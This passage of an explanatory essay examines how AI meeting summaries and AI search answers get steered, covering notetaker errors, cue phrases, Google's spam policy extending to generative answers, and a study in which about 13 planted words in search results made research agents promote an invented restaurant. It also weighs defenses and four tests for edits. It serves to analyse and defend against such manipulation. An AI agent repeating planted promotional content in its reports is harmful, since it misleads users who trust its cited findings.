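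In the paper's one example, a summary made from audio alone reported that a chip delivery was late but left out the outcome, which was to continue the work that didn't depend on the chip. The summary included the outcome when the system also had the organization's emails, slides and list of names. One example cannot show how common such omissions are.

The benchmark measures whether action items go to the right person. With audio alone, accuracy was 48.5% for the OpenAI system and 6.9% for the Gemini system. The additional material raised these figures to 69.0% and 63.0%. The two systems' scores are not directly comparable, because Gemini's required an exact match and OpenAI's gave partial credit. In one case, the OpenAI system assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan", a name it had made up. A speaker who says "action item" may therefore get the task into the notes but have it assigned to the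 wrong person.

Notetakers can make such errors easier to find by linking each line of the summary to the passage it came from. A reader could then see that the summary had dropped a "probably", or that a "decision" was only a suggestion. These links don't reveal omissions, so a notetaker could also highlight the parts of the transcript that no summary line links to, and readers could skim those for anything important.

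Speaker labels would show whose points filled the summary. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models use notes from group discussions, starts note lines with tags for the participants who made each point. One of its prompts also includes an instruction to keep qualifiers, uncertainty and disagreement. With these labels, a reader could see that one person supplied four of the five key takeaways, or that nobody else had supported a supposed decision. The labels must be right to be useful, but even with voice samples and a list of names, the systems in *OSynth* were poor at giving a person the same name from one meeting to the next, with consistency scores of 0.48 for OpenAI and 0.35 for Gemini.

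Participants can spot a gap without a checklist because they remember the meeting. In the comments on Schneier on Security, the former faculty minute-taker describes using the AI summary only as a first draft, then posting the edited version with the recording and a readable transcript. Another reader compares relying on a notetaker to trusting a secretary's notes blindly, and would require everyone to review the notes before the meeting ends. That is probably the best time to review them, because people still remember what they agreed. Even if a participant who benefits from an omission stays quiet about it, the others have no reason to.

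Evron and Schneier expect social pressure to discourage obvious gaming, and they also propose software that detects the techniques and gives cue phrases less weight. But stating conclusions clearly was good practice in meetings long before AI. A chair might say "the decision is June" after everyone has agreed, while another speaker might use the same words before anyone has. Banning the phrase would penalize both, even though the chair's statement belongs in the summary.

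Real meetings may have too few clear conclusions rather than too many. The *OSynth* researchers had to remove tidy closing recaps from their generated transcripts because the recaps made the transcripts look artificial next to real ones. A better rule would require anyone who announces a decision or takeaway to pause for objections, and require the notes to record any that follow. Evron and Schneier's other idea, weighting statements by the speaker's role, seems less promising because it would mostly help managers.

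### Google's rules for AI answers

Search engines can penalize publishers who try to manipulate AI summaries of web pages, which have no meeting participants to review them. An earlier version of Google's spam policy defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems to rank highly. *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (Search Engine Roundtable, May 15, 2026) reported that the definition now included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", a change Google described as a clarification. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds them with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers.

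Google's policy prohibits hidden text, such as white words on a white background, repeating words so often that the text sounds unnatural, and producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The last rule could cover the vendor that delivered 13 posts in 28 minutes. The policy does not list headings, summary boxes or cue phrases. Google can act against unlisted practices, but it gives no general test for when writing for AI answers becomes manipulation. A publisher who adds an honest summary to a page probably runs little risk.

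Rules for authors are hard to enforce. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to research from Cornell Tech. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same Reddit threads and other publicly editable pages for related questions, so one added comment could influence many answers.

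The researchers tested three open systems on 176 questions. They added about 13 words to a search result before the agent received it, without posting anything online. In one example, the added text promoted an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report described the restaurant as highly recommended. When a search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned what it promoted. Across all runs, the figure was 22% to 37%, although the paper's abstract presents the higher range as a share of all reports.

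Google's policy is hard to enforce against such a comment because it is visible and short, contains no command, and appears on someone else's site. Google could lower the ranking of the whole thread, but that would also penalize everyone who had posted honest advice there. A report based on the comment would also pass a faithfulness check, because the cited page does recommend the restaurant.

Zhang and colleagues examined three defenses for the agents themselves:

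- **Blocking sites with user-generated content** stops the attack but also removes genuine advice. The researchers conclude that it makes reports worse, but their quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score is not sensitive enough to show the loss.
- **Screening the retrieved text** for unusual wording failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments. A filter that removed odd-sounding passages would mostly have removed honest ones. Having a language model check every search result would add 33% to 61% more model calls. The researchers estimated this cost but did not report how many planted comments such a check would catch.
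- **Comparing finished reports** did not help either. Altered reports resembled clean reports on the same question more than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. That comparison is unfair, because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, the conclusion is probably right, since one extra restaurant changes little in a long report.

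The researchers could not test the attack on Google's or OpenAI's research agents without posting false content online. They also did not measure how long planted comments would survive moderation. After an early version of their paper became public, several online communities reported similar attacks and changed their moderation. Moderators are better placed than a search engine to deal with such manipulation because they can delete a single comment.

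### Four tests for an edit

Martinez proposes four tests for separating legitimate editing from manipulation, and an edit must pass all four. The facts and qualifications must remain true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The text must inform readers and not give the model hidden commands. Finally, the author must disclose any commercial interest and must not invent criticism of competitors. The table applies the tests to three edits.

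| Test | "The key takeaway is" before a true statement | A heading that describes its section | An invented statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | Passes, if the speaker keeps any caveats | Passes | Fails |
| Authentic evidence | Passes, because it adds no evidence | Passes, because it adds no evidence | Fails |
| No hidden commands | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disclosure and fairness | Depends on whether listeners know the speaker's interests | Passes, if any commercial interest is clear | Depends on the page |

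The invented statistic fails no matter how natural it sounds, and even if the author admits to selling the product. A heading can also fail if it changes the meaning of the text below it, as "Proven to cut costs" does above a paragraph about an unfinished trial, even though every sentence in that paragraph is true.

The cue phrase is the hardest to judge because calling something "key" is an opinion, which nobody can verify like a number. Martinez designed the tests for edited web pages, where a reviewer can compare the new text with the old. A spoken remark has no earlier version, so the best comparison is with the rest of the discussion. If three colleagues have just objected to a plan, "the key takeaway is that we all support the plan" fails the first test.

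Applying the tests strictly would also have drawbacks. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers who honestly describe their own products, while lenient ones favor whoever can produce the most text.

The four tests can also miss wording that leads a summary to omit a relevant fact. "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun" contains no false evidence and no command, so it could pass all four if the overrun really is temporary and everyone knows the speaker runs the project. If the summary then leaves out the overrun, the speaker has broken no rule, and only a check for missing facts would find the omission.
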